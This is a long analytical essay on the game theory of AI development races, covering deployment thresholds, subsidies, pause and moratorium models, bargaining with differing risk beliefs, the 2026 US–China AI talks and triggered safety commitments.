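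With a cost of 10, a loss of 100 and a 90% chance that its own system is safe, a developer's threshold falls from 11.1 to 5.6 if it thinks the rival's system is 5 percentage points less likely to be safe. At 10 points the threshold falls to zero, and the developer would deploy even a worthless system to get there first. The size of the catastrophe matters again here, but a larger loss makes the developer more willing to deploy. If the loss were 200, a difference of 5 points would be enough to bring the threshold to zero.

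Two developers can each believe that the other is less safe, as we would expect from Van den Steen's effect, although at most one of them is right. Tan cites as examples Dario Amodei's argument that Anthropic has to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk's founding of xAI to counter labs he considered misguided. These accounts are convenient for the people who give them, but even if they believe them for that reason, their beliefs speed up a race just as much as well-founded ones would.

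General worry about AI and distrust of a rival reinforce each other. If a party thinks its rival's system is half again as likely to fail as its own, the cautious party compares 30% with 20%, but the confident party compares only 1.5% with 1%. Tan's formula then gives these thresholds:

| Each party's view of its rival | Cautious party deploys above | Confident party deploys above |
|---|---|---|
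| As likely to fail as itself | 12.5 | 10.1 |
| A quarter more likely to fail | 6.3 | 9.8 |
| Half again as likely to fail | 0 | 9.6 |

The order reverses once each party thinks its rival is about a tenth more likely to fail. For the cautious party, that means putting the rival's risk at 22% instead of 20%. A regulator therefore cannot tell which lab will hurry from the two risk estimates alone. It also needs to know what each lab thinks of the other's precautions. Independent tests of both labs' systems could shrink the saviour premium even if the labs never agreed on how likely a catastrophe is.

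The formula overstates the benefit of deploying early because it assumes that the first deployment ends the race and so prevents the rival's mistake. If the rival would deploy its own system a year later anyway, deploying first prevents much less harm and adds another danger.

### Subsidising the more careful developer

A government that cannot stop a race might try to help the more careful lab win it, for example with cheap computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines when this works. In its model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance.

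When developers are identical, making computing power cheaper for everyone has two opposite effects. Performance grows with computing power to the power β. The odds of a safe outcome grow with the computing power spent on safety to the power α, but shrink with performance to the power θ. Doubling both kinds of spending therefore multiplies those odds by

2^(α − θβ)

Cheap computing power makes the race safer only if it helps safety research more than it adds to the danger by improving performance. If α and β are both 0.5, the odds rise by 19% when θ is 0.5 and fall by 16% when θ is 1.5.

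Jensen and colleagues then give two developers different beliefs about how much safety a given amount of computing power provides. The "safety-conscious" developer thinks safety takes a lot of computing power. In the main example, it is right and its rival underestimates how much is needed. A subsidy in that example halves the price that one of them pays.

Suppose only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the two developers' beliefs are far enough apart, subsidising the safety-conscious one is safer than giving its rival the same subsidy, because the rival thinks safety is trivially easy. If their beliefs are closer, this advantage may disappear or reverse, and subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often lowers safety. Even when beliefs are far apart, the result fails if every developer can cause a disaster whether or not it wins.

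"Safety-conscious" can also mean that a developer expects a disaster to do more harm. On that definition, it is often better to subsidise the less worried developer. That developer then feels less pressure and can spend more on safety, while its worried rival still won't sacrifice much safety to compete. If the worried developer gets the subsidy instead, its rival cuts back on safety to keep up, and the worried developer may not be able to compensate with extra safety spending of its own.

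A large enough subsidy to either developer avoids these problems, because the other can no longer compete and the favoured one can spend freely on safety. This assumes that the favoured developer wants performance only to win. If it also wants powerful AI sooner for other reasons, it may spend the subsidy on speed.

Jensen and colleagues checked all these claims numerically by solving the model for many combinations of parameters, but they did not prove them in general. Their results are a good reason not to assume that helping the more careful lab makes everyone safer, but a government cannot use them to decide which real lab to help.

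### When fear can stop a race

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) are more hopeful than Tan about the effect of fear. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The first to build AGI receives a payoff of A and the second receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a probability x of being first, where x is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

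A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of winning. If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, in which each will keep to the baseline pace if it expects the other to do the same. Both may still accelerate, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will bear c whether or not it does the same.

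Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same danger, and they list differing perceptions as a limitation. Their formulas can still show what would happen if perceptions differed. Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3, so that a country gains 0.2 × 80 = 16 by accelerating alone. Let a catastrophe cost each country 100. The cautious country thinks acceleration has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, so its expected cost is 20. The confident country thinks the chance is 1%, so its expected cost is 1.

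| | Payoff the cautious party expects | Payoff the confident party expects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 56 | 75 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 24 | 43 |
| Both accelerate | 40 | 59 |

The cautious party would keep to the baseline pace if its rival did, but the confident party accelerates whatever its rival does. Knowing this, the cautious party accelerates too, which gives it 40 rather than 24. One confident party is therefore enough to start a race that the other enters reluctantly. Even the confident party would be slightly better off if neither accelerated than if both did, so an agreement that both could enforce might appeal to it.

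Beliefs about when AGI will arrive also matter. Abraham and colleagues describe a race in rounds, where countries earn something from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives. With the figures above and a 10% chance of AGI arriving in each round, the confident party keeps to the baseline pace only if that earns it at least 1.7 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be at least 15. A party that expects AGI soon is therefore harder to restrain than one that sees the same danger but expects AGI later.

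How likely a catastrophe must seem before a party will pause depends on how bad the party thinks it would be compared with how good winning would be. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, calculates that a party will join a rival's pause if the odds it gives catastrophe exceed the ratio of its gain from winning to its loss from catastrophe. The same rule applies to a party deciding alone. The cautious party would therefore accept a mutual pause if it considers catastrophe more than 4 times as bad as winning is good, while the confident party would need to consider it more than 99 times as bad. If both consider extinction hundreds of times as bad as winning is good, they can agree to pause while still disagreeing just as much about its probability.

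### What a party expects if it waits

Tan and the RAND researchers, Abraham and colleagues, reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about the rival. Tan considers a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is "the default". Waiting then does not reduce the danger, so the danger does not affect the decision. Abraham and colleagues consider countries that can still choose whether to race, so a country that holds back may find that its rival does too.

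Tan's model can cover both cases with one extra quantity, the probability r that the rival will deploy if a party waits. If nobody deploys, both parties get zero. When the winner takes everything, a party then deploys if V exceeds

(I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D) / π

When r is 100%, this is Tan's preemption threshold, and when r is zero, it is the survival threshold. With the same cost of 10 and loss of 100, the two parties deploy above these values:

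| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Cautious party | Confident party |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 10.1 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 10.6 |
| 0% | 37.5 | 11.1 |

Being certain that its rival will hold back triples the cautious party's threshold but raises the confident party's by only a tenth. The cautious party's fear restrains it only when it believes the other side will also hold back, so it needs assurance about a rival that has little reason of its own to wait. This is why Tan contrasts the AI race with nuclear deterrence. A country that did not strike first in the Cold War could expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to wait.

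Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, will not stop the race, because the winner would still take everything. This prediction follows if the disaster changes only the parties' estimates of the danger. If each side also saw the other halt its projects in response, r would fall, and at least the cautious party would have a reason to wait.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) goes further and finds that enough fear can make a state pause even if its rival is certain to race. It models a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance at virtually all economically relevant work. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and still wins causes none. If the two states are equally capable and technological uncertainty is set to the paper's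 lower value, a state that pauses still wins 18% of the time against one that races. Pausing alone therefore reduces the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%.

Under their formulas, a mutual pause is stable if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each state should pause whatever its rival does. Both thresholds are lower when the winner gains a smaller advantage or when there is more uncertainty about the technology. Doubling that uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then does less to improve a state's chance of winning.

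Roussel and colleagues leave the case where parties hold different beliefs to future work, but one can explore it by keeping the winning chances they use and changing only the risk each party perceives. The next table shows how large the harm from a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the benefit from a safe win, before each party would pause.

| Party's estimate of the risk from racing | It pauses if its rival pauses | It pauses even if its rival races |
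|---|---|---|
| 20% (cautious party) | 0.9 | 6.0 |
| 1% (confident party) | 38 | 171 |

If both parties consider a catastrophe ten times as bad as a win is good, the cautious party pauses and the confident party races. If they consider it 40 times as bad, the confident party also pauses, because it can expect the cautious party to pause whatever it does. In the example based on the RAND model, by contrast, the cautious party joined the race.

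The result depends on a state being able to pause and still win the race, even though Roussel and colleagues describe a pause as a temporary halt to maximise safety. If pausing meant stopping entirely, a state could not reduce the danger by pausing alone, so it would lose this reason to pause. Their model better describes a state that continues slowly and carefully.

They also argue that a moratorium is becoming more realistic because governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence includes opinion polls, public statements by researchers and the AI safety institutes that several countries founded from 2023 onwards. Trump's dismissal of extinction fears in September 2026 is evidence against this. Two of the paper's seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*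 (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion, that adding cumulative risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

These models differ in how much a party can reduce the danger by holding back. In Tan's model, holding back does not reduce the danger at all. In the RAND model, it does so only if the rival also holds back, and in the moratorium model, it always does so somewhat. Tan's assumption fits the last weeks of a race, when a rival is visibly about to deploy. The RAND assumption fits the years before, so that is the better time to seek an agreement.

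### What rivals should know about each other

Tan finds that knowing how far a rival has got can slow a race or speed it up, depending on the stage of the race. If reliable monitoring shows that the rival is years from AGI, the leader is no longer under pressure to deploy early and can take its time over safety. Near the end, a lagging state could learn from the same monitoring that its rival is about to win, and it might rush out an unsafe system first.

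Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, whose work Jensen and colleagues summarise, found that publicly revealing capabilities reduces risk except in a highly hostile race where a developer can almost guarantee victory by cutting corners on safety. Stafford and Trager found that a leader who is far enough ahead has an incentive to share some of its technology with a laggard that leaves the race in return.

What parties with different beliefs learn about each other matters. News that a rival is close behind increases the pressure to deploy, whereas evidence that the rival is respecting a pause lowers r, and evidence that its safety work is sound lowers the saviour premium. Inspectors could therefore report whether a state has kept to an agreed limit and how its systems performed in safety tests, without publishing exactly how close it is to AGI.

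### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes two ways to raise the deployment threshold. One is to impose an extra penalty on the leader if its system proves unsafe. This penalty does not cancel out, because it falls only on the leader. A penalty of 2D raises the threshold to the level a social planner would choose, because the leader then accounts for the loss to both sides. In the example with a 90% chance of safety, that means a penalty of 200 and a threshold of 33.3.

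The other way is to promise the follower part of the prize. The share that achieves the same threshold is

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

which is one third in the example. With an equal split, neither developer would gain anything by going first.

The two remedies work very differently when the parties disagree about the risk. The next table shows how each remedy affects the cautious party and the confident party.

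| | Cautious party deploys above | Confident party deploys above |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 12.5 | 10.1 |
| Penalty of 200 if the system proves unsafe | 62.5 | 12.1 |
| One third of the prize for the follower | 37.5 | 30.3 |

The penalty mainly restrains the party that was already worried, since the confident party sees only a 1% chance of paying it. Sharing the prize restrains both, because its effect does not depend on either party's estimate of the danger. Tan's practical version of liability would also restrain the confident party. A developer would deposit money in advance and lose it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed, so the confident party could not dismiss the loss as unlikely.

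Sharing the prize removes a lab's wish to win, but not its wish to keep a careless rival from deploying first. In the example, a lab that believed its rival's system was 10 points less safe than its own would still want to deploy first, even if the two had agreed to split the prize equally. An agreement between two labs that distrust each other's safety work would need to address that distrust directly.

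### Races in the laboratory

The models assume that players calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually play. They recruited 471 people online and analysed data from 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company and in every round chose Safe development, which moved it one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the rival did.

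A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were level. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% if they had chosen it in every round.

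| Maximum risk of a setback | Share of Unsafe choices | Units each can expect if both always choose Unsafe for nine rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 61 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 27 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 7 |

Two players who always chose Safe for nine rounds would each receive 59 units. At the highest risk, 90%, people chose Unsafe more than half the time, even though they could lose most of their earnings if both did so. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They added the 10% condition later, and people chose Unsafe significantly more often there. A separate test of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices in the race.

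The rival's behaviour was a better predictor. In a model that also accounted for race position and the player's own last move, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. The analysis was exploratory, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn that it does not establish cause and effect. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead were significantly less likely to choose Unsafe in only one version of the analysis, and only after both players had chosen Safe. In a simpler version, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

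This experiment cannot show whether Tan or the RAND researchers are right. Both players faced the same risk and knew what it was, so they had nothing to disagree about. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it. In Tan's model a private loss does not cancel out, so fear should have restrained these players more than it would restrain labs facing a shared catastrophe. It restrained them very little, which is discouraging, although no player risked more than a few pounds.

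In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, in races with two to five players. The models had no common strategy, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some recalled the rules well but were poor at tracking the race or calculating expected payoffs, and describing the same game differently could change their choices. Simulated races between language models are therefore poor evidence of how labs or governments would behave.

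## Bargaining over safety commitments when beliefs differ

A safety commitment between rivals, such as a pause or a limit on computing power, has to leave each rival better off, by its own estimates, than racing would. Political scientists study the same condition in disputes between states, where the alternative to a deal is war.

### The bargaining range

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight at all, when a war destroys lives and money that a settlement would save. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, restate his model. Two states dispute something worth 1, such as a territory, which they can divide in any proportion. In a war the first state wins everything with probability p, and the fighting costs the two states c₁ and c₂. The first state therefore expects p − c₁ from war and the second expects 1 − p − c₂. Both prefer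 peace if the first state's share lies between

p − c₁ and p + c₂

These deals make up the *bargaining range*, whose width equals the combined cost of the war. If the states are equally strong and war would cost each of them 0.1, both prefer any division between 40:60 and 60:40 to fighting.

The calculation assumes both states use the same p. If each gives itself a 60% chance of winning, each expects 0.5 from fighting, and only an equal split will satisfy both. If each estimates 65%, no split will satisfy both. The range closes when the two estimates add up to more than 100% plus the combined cost of the war, which is how *mutual optimism* can lead to fighting. As Fey and Ramsay point out in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), this can happen without both states thinking they are likely to win. Estimates of 85% and 40% would also close the range in this example.

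Fearon did not think optimism alone explained war, since the states could compare their information and agree on each side's chance of winning. He argued that secrets and bluffing prevent this, because a state that looks stronger gets better terms. AI developers have the same problem. A lab that demonstrates its best unreleased model to prove its lead may help its rival catch up.

### What worry does to the range

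Suppose the prize is the lead in advanced AI, still worth 1, and racing for it could cause a catastrophe that leaves neither party with it. A deal to slow down would remove this risk, and the parties could divide the prize by sharing computing power, markets or revenue. A party that gives itself a probability w of winning and puts the risk at r expects w(1 − r) from racing. The risk lowers the expected value of racing as the cost of a war lowers that of fighting, except that each party makes its own estimate of the risk.

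In this example, the cautious party gives itself a 50% chance of winning the race, and the confident party gives itself 60%. The table shows what each party expects from racing under its usual risk estimate, and what each would expect if they agreed about the risk.

| Risk of catastrophe | Cautious party | Confident party | Total | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 1% | 0.400 | 0.594 | 0.994 | 0.006 |
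| Both believe 1% | 0.495 | 0.594 | 1.089 | none |
| Both believe 20% | 0.400 | 0.480 | 0.880 | 0.120 |

With estimates of 20% and 1%, the parties have only 0.6% of the prize to bargain over. The cautious party needs at least 40% and the confident party at least 59.4%, so any deal gives the confident party between 59.4% and 60%, however well the other side negotiates. Inspections that cost 1% of the prize would be enough to rule out a deal. The parties would race if both believed the 1% estimate, and would have 12% of the prize to bargain over if both believed the 20% estimate.

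The room for a deal is

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ − (w₁ + w₂ − 1)

The first two terms measure the parties' worry and the bracket measures their excess optimism. With the usual estimates, the expression is 0.100 + 0.006 − 0.100, so nearly all the room for a deal comes from the cautious party's fear. That fear also lowers the smallest share the cautious party will accept from 49.5% to 40%. Even if both sides thought they had equal chances of winning and split the gain from a deal equally, the cautious party would get about 45% of the prize and the confident party 55%.

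A government that admits during talks that it fears a catastrophe weakens its own position, so its negotiators have a reason to hide how frightened it is. An admission is more credible for the same reason. The exception is a government that expects to lose the AI race, since it may exaggerate the danger to persuade whoever is ahead to slow down.

Optimism about one's own chances reduces the room for a deal less when the cautious party is the optimistic one. If the cautious party put its own chances at 60% and the confident party put its own at 50%, the total would be 0.975 and the room for a deal would be four times as large.

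The example treats a catastrophe as no worse than losing the race. If a catastrophe instead left each party worse off by a further 1, equal to the value of the prize, the cautious party would accept a share of only 20%, while the confident party would still demand 58.4%. A deal would then be much easier to reach, but the cautious party could lose even more by it. The example also assumes that a deal removes all the danger. If it removed only half, the cautious party would need 44.4% of the prize and the confident party 59.7%. Those shares add up to more than the whole prize, so a treaty that only reduces the danger can be impossible even when one that removes it is just possible.

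### What a rival's willingness to fight reveals

The estimates of 50% and 60% could come from different priors or from different private information, and political scientists disagree about whether each can cause a war. Alastair Smith and Allan Stam assumed different priors in *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004). In their model, two nations disagree about which would eventually win, and this disagreement is a basic cause of the war. Fighting then gives them evidence, and they can settle once their beliefs are close enough.

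Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, objected that explaining war by differing priors comes close to saying that nations fight because they like to. Like Aumann, they treated differences in education, culture and experience as differences in information. Even with a common prior, the same news can make beliefs diverge. Suppose there are six equally likely states, and country A would win a war in states 1 and 2. The true state is 2. Country A knows only that the state is 2, 5 or 6, and country B knows only that it is 2, 3 or 5, so both give A a 1/3 chance of winning. If both learn that the state is not 3, A's estimate stays at 1/3 but B's rises to 1/2.

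Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”*, replied that assuming different priors is useful for studying how rational opponents who disagree might settle during a war. That is a fair defence for anyone who has to write rules, because a negotiator whose rival has a persistently different estimate needs to know which deals remain possible, even if he cannot explain where that estimate came from.

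Fey and Ramsay (2007) make a stronger argument against optimism that comes from secrets, which they illustrate with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens. A 4 is good against a random roll, so Alice might agree to play with a 4, 5 or 6. But Bob follows the same rule, so if he agrees he must have at least a 4, and her 4 can only tie or lose. She should therefore play only with a 5 or 6. Bob reasons the same way, which makes a 5 too weak as well. That leaves only 6s, and if both players have a 6 they tie and still pay the fee, so they never play.

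The general theorem applies the same reasoning to war. It assumes that two states share a prior, that war happens only if both choose it, and that both can see when it is about to happen. Each must then expect to do at least as well from war as from a settlement, on average across the situations in which war breaks out. But under a shared prior, their chances of winning in those situations add up to 100%, and both suffer losses from fighting, so they cannot both expect to do as well as they would by settling. A general who learns that the enemy is also willing to fight should conclude that he has overrated his own army or underrated the enemy's. Fey and Ramsay prove that the result holds even if leaders ignore unpleasant news, but concede that it may fail if the states have different priors.

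Slantchev and Tarar disputed the assumption that war needs both sides' consent, because under that assumption one state can impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. In their model, one state makes an offer and the other accepts it or goes to war. Suppose they are dividing something worth 1, the second state has a 75% chance of winning a war if it is strong and 25% if it is weak, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A strong opponent will accept no less than 0.65, and a weak one will accept 0.15. The first state does best by offering 0.15 unless it thinks the opponent is more than about 71% likely to be strong. The low offer avoids giving a weak opponent more than it would accept, but the first state knows it will lead to war if the opponent is strong.

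Fey and Ramsay would let the first state make a better offer before war begins. Slantchev and Tarar reply that if that state could always prevent war by continuing to talk, it would never need to offer anything, and the dissatisfied state would be stuck forever with an arrangement it considers worse than war.

Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, found that once a state is optimistic enough to risk a low offer that a strong opponent would reject, more optimism makes war less likely. A state that sees a 70% chance of a strong opponent makes the low offer and expects a 70% chance of war, while a state that sees a 10% chance makes the same offer and expects only a 10% chance of war. They tried four definitions of mutual optimism, including estimates that add up to more than 100%, and found that none was both necessary and sufficient for war. War can break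 out even between two very pessimistic states, because the less pessimistic one makes larger demands to prove that it is stronger than it looks.

The dispute limits what a negotiator can learn from the bargaining range, the set of divisions that meet both sides' minimums. If each side can walk away and no such division exists, the two sides will not reach a deal. If one exists, they may still fail to agree on it because they bluff or demand too much.

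### Which assumptions fit an AI race

Fey and Ramsay's theorem does not apply well to AI. A lab or a state can race without its rival's consent, and it may do so secretly, so the rival might not know that a race has resumed. The theorem also requires both sides to know that fighting wastes some of what they are fighting over. The confident party sees only a 1% risk in racing, so it has little to gain by settling.

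The reasoning of the dice game still applies when a rival has secrets. If the rival turns down a generous deal, it may have good results that it has not published, so the other party should lower its estimate of its own chance of winning. But a rival that insists on 59.4% of the prize may think it has a 60% chance of winning with a 1% risk of catastrophe, or a 74% chance of winning with a 20% risk. In the second case, the rival fears catastrophe but believes it has a large lead. Showing a government in that position evidence of the danger would do little to change its mind if it already accepts that evidence.

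Slantchev and Tarar's assumption that one side can act alone fits AI better, but in their model a refusal ends the talks. Rivals in an AI race can refuse an offer, keep building, and negotiate again months later, so they are more likely to delay an agreement than to end talks for good.

### Waiting to persuade the other side

The economist Muhamet Yildiz studied whether optimism causes such delays. In *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (2003), two parties divide a prize over many rounds. One party is chosen at random to make the offer in each round, and each is too optimistic about how often it will be chosen. Yildiz proved that they still agree immediately if both will remain optimistic for long enough.

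Suppose each party thinks it has a 90% chance of making each future offer, and each round of delay destroys 10% of the prize. In the last round, whoever makes the offer can keep everything. One round earlier, each party expects 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the prize from waiting. These expectations add up to more than the whole prize, so the parties cannot agree, and the same is true in each of the five rounds before the last. Six rounds before the last, the losses from delay reduce what each expects from waiting to 0.48 of the prize, so they settle. They would also settle at once in any earlier round. In all these rounds, whoever makes the offer has to give the other party almost half the prize to stop it from waiting, so making the offer is worth only a few per cent of the prize. The parties still disagree about who will make future offers, but little of the prize depends on it.

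The result changes if the parties expect to learn. In *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), Yildiz lets them revise their beliefs as they see who makes the offers. Each expects events to prove it right, after which its rival will accept less. They wait until a date that an observer could calculate in advance, then settle. The wait may be very long if they are patient enough, but they agree immediately if they learn slowly relative to what they lose by delaying.

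A cautious party may likewise put off a deal because it expects a warning shot to persuade its rival. Suppose the chance of such an incident next year is 50% in a world headed for catastrophe and 2% in a safe one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 25. The next table applies these figures to the parties from the first example, who give themselves 50% and 60% chances of winning. It assumes they split the gain equally whenever a deal exists.

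| | Cautious party | Confident party |
|---|---|---|
| Chance it gives to the incident | 11.6% | 2.5% |
| Smallest share it accepts today | 40.0% | 59.4% |
| Smallest share after an incident | 6.9% | 47.9% |
| Smallest share after a quiet year | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| Share it would get in a deal today | 40.3% | 59.7% |
| Share it would get in a deal after an incident | 29.5% | 70.5% |
| Value it expects from waiting a year | 0.426 | 0.600 |

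The payoffs the parties expect from waiting add up to 1.026, more than the whole prize, which is worth 1. They therefore do not settle today, even though a deal exists that both prefer to racing. They would settle now if waiting destroyed 2.5% of the prize's value.

An incident would make a deal much easier to reach but would cut the cautious party's share from 40% to 29%, because that party would then put the risk at 86% and accept almost any terms. After a quiet year, the cautious party would worry less and ask for more, and the narrow room for a deal would disappear.

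The confident party has no bargaining reason to reassure its rival, because a worried rival will settle for less. In Yildiz's model, by contrast, each party gains by convincing the other that it holds the stronger position. The cautious party gains by alarming the confident one, but only if it doesn't become more alarmed itself. Sharing evidence it has already taken into account would meet that condition, so a worried lab has a further reason to disclose its test results instead of waiting for an accident.

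The calculation overstates the case for waiting because it does not include the possibility that the catastrophe comes before the warning. The parties can also avoid the choice between settling and waiting by agreeing now on what each will do if an incident occurs.

### The US–China talks of 2026

The talks between the United States and China offer a partial test of these ideas. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). The same month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Li expected the talks in September to cover the most advanced models, theft of intellectual property and the risks of open-source AI (*US-China AI rivalry, part 1*, 2026).

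The public outcome of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September was narrower. The Chinese and American texts both create a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but neither limits what either country may build. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two side by side. They are almost identical, except that the American version calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

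Before the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent outlined Washington's aims for the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump, however, had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At Shenzhen he also opposed global regulation of AI (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, EconoTimes, 2026).

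Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in an interview the next day, Bessent described a more specific result, an agreement that humans should take part in any military decision that AI makes. Later in the interview, he limited this to decisions to launch major operations, which would leave many smaller decisions to machines. Xinhua's report does not mention a military agreement.

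The bargaining model would predict roughly this outcome for two governments that both hope to win, when at least one sees little danger. They agreed only on measures that hardly affect who wins. Bessent made the same distinction when he said the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition". He also said that American labs needed to keep their lead, and that China was probably many years behind in building its own chips. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

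The test is weak because nobody outside the two governments knows the probabilities they use. Xi took a more measured tone than Trump about AI's dangers, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), but his request for coordination does not prove he is more worried. A party that sees only a 1% risk but gives itself a 30% chance of winning would accept 29.7% of the prize, less than the cautious party's 40%. So a government may want a deal because it fears AI or because it expects to lose.

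Governments may more easily reach a deal on narrower dangers that they already agree about. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the website of a Geneva security-policy centre, names four that recur in many countries' policies: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. It adds that American proposals and Chinese standards both single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ computing operations, and that both countries are developing tests for dangerous abilities before release. Governments can adopt similar rules without sharing beliefs about extinction, and the piece calls loss of control the most debated of the four. Keeping weapons out of terrorists' hands is an easier subject, because neither government has to give up its place in the AI race to do it.

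Distrust about compliance could have produced the same modest agreement even if both governments were very worried. Suppose both put the risk at 20%, which leaves ample room for a deal, but each suspects that the other will secretly keep racing and leave it with nothing. If each puts the chance of cheating above 12%, no division of the prize satisfies both. Fearon treated this as a separate cause of war, a *commitment problem*, in which both sides would prefer a deal but neither can trust the other to keep it. Persuading a distrustful government that AI is more dangerous would help only a little, while inspections would help a great deal. The reverse is true for a government that does not believe in the danger.

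The limits a government refuses can show whether it doubts the danger or distrusts the other side. A government that sees no danger would reject a limit on development even with perfect inspection, whereas one that is worried but distrustful would accept an inspected limit and reject an uninspected one. The announced terms contain no limit, inspected or uninspected. Trump cited American leadership, not Chinese cheating, as his reason for avoiding guardrails, which suggests that belief or ambition matters more than distrust on the American side. But a president who privately worried about cheating might give the same reason.

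The governments' agreements so far would be hard to check. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military pledge will work, and an outsider could rarely tell whether a person had approved a strike. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not identify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. An absence of alerts could mean that nothing has gone wrong or that somebody is hiding an accident. The channel could still provide some evidence about compliance, because whenever a serious incident becomes public, each government can check whether the other had reported it.

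## Writing commitments that depend on future evidence

When the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, neither announced what it would do after an alert. A *contingent commitment*, which is a promise to act only if a stated event (the trigger) occurs, would settle that in advance. Rivals may agree to such a promise more readily than to an immediate limit, because a party that thinks the trigger is unlikely expects that it probably won't have to act.

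### Why a triggered pause can succeed where a flat one fails

Suppose a pause in AI development would cost the confident party 30. It would be worth 50 to the cautious party, but only if the next models fail a test for dangerous capabilities. If they pass, the pause is worth nothing. The confident party puts the chance of failure at 2% and the cautious party at 40%. (These are estimates of the test result, not of a catastrophe.)

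Under a flat pause, which starts now whatever the test will show, the confident party loses 30. The cautious party expects to gain only 0.4 × 50 = 20, so it cannot offer enough to make up for that loss. If the pause starts only after a failed test, the cautious party still expects to gain 20, but the confident party expects to lose only 0.02 × 30 = 0.6. Any concession worth between 0.6 and 20, such as access to a market, would then leave both better off by their own estimates.

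| Chance of failure (confident / cautious) | Expected cost to the confident party | Expected gain to the cautious party | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% / 2% | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 40% / 40% | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| 2% / 40% | 0.6 | 20 | 19.4 |
| 40% / 2% | 12 | 1 | none |

A trigger helps even when the parties agree, because it avoids unnecessary pauses. Disagreement makes the deal more attractive if the party that a pause would hurt thinks the trigger is unlikely. In the last row, that party thinks the trigger is likely, so no deal is possible.

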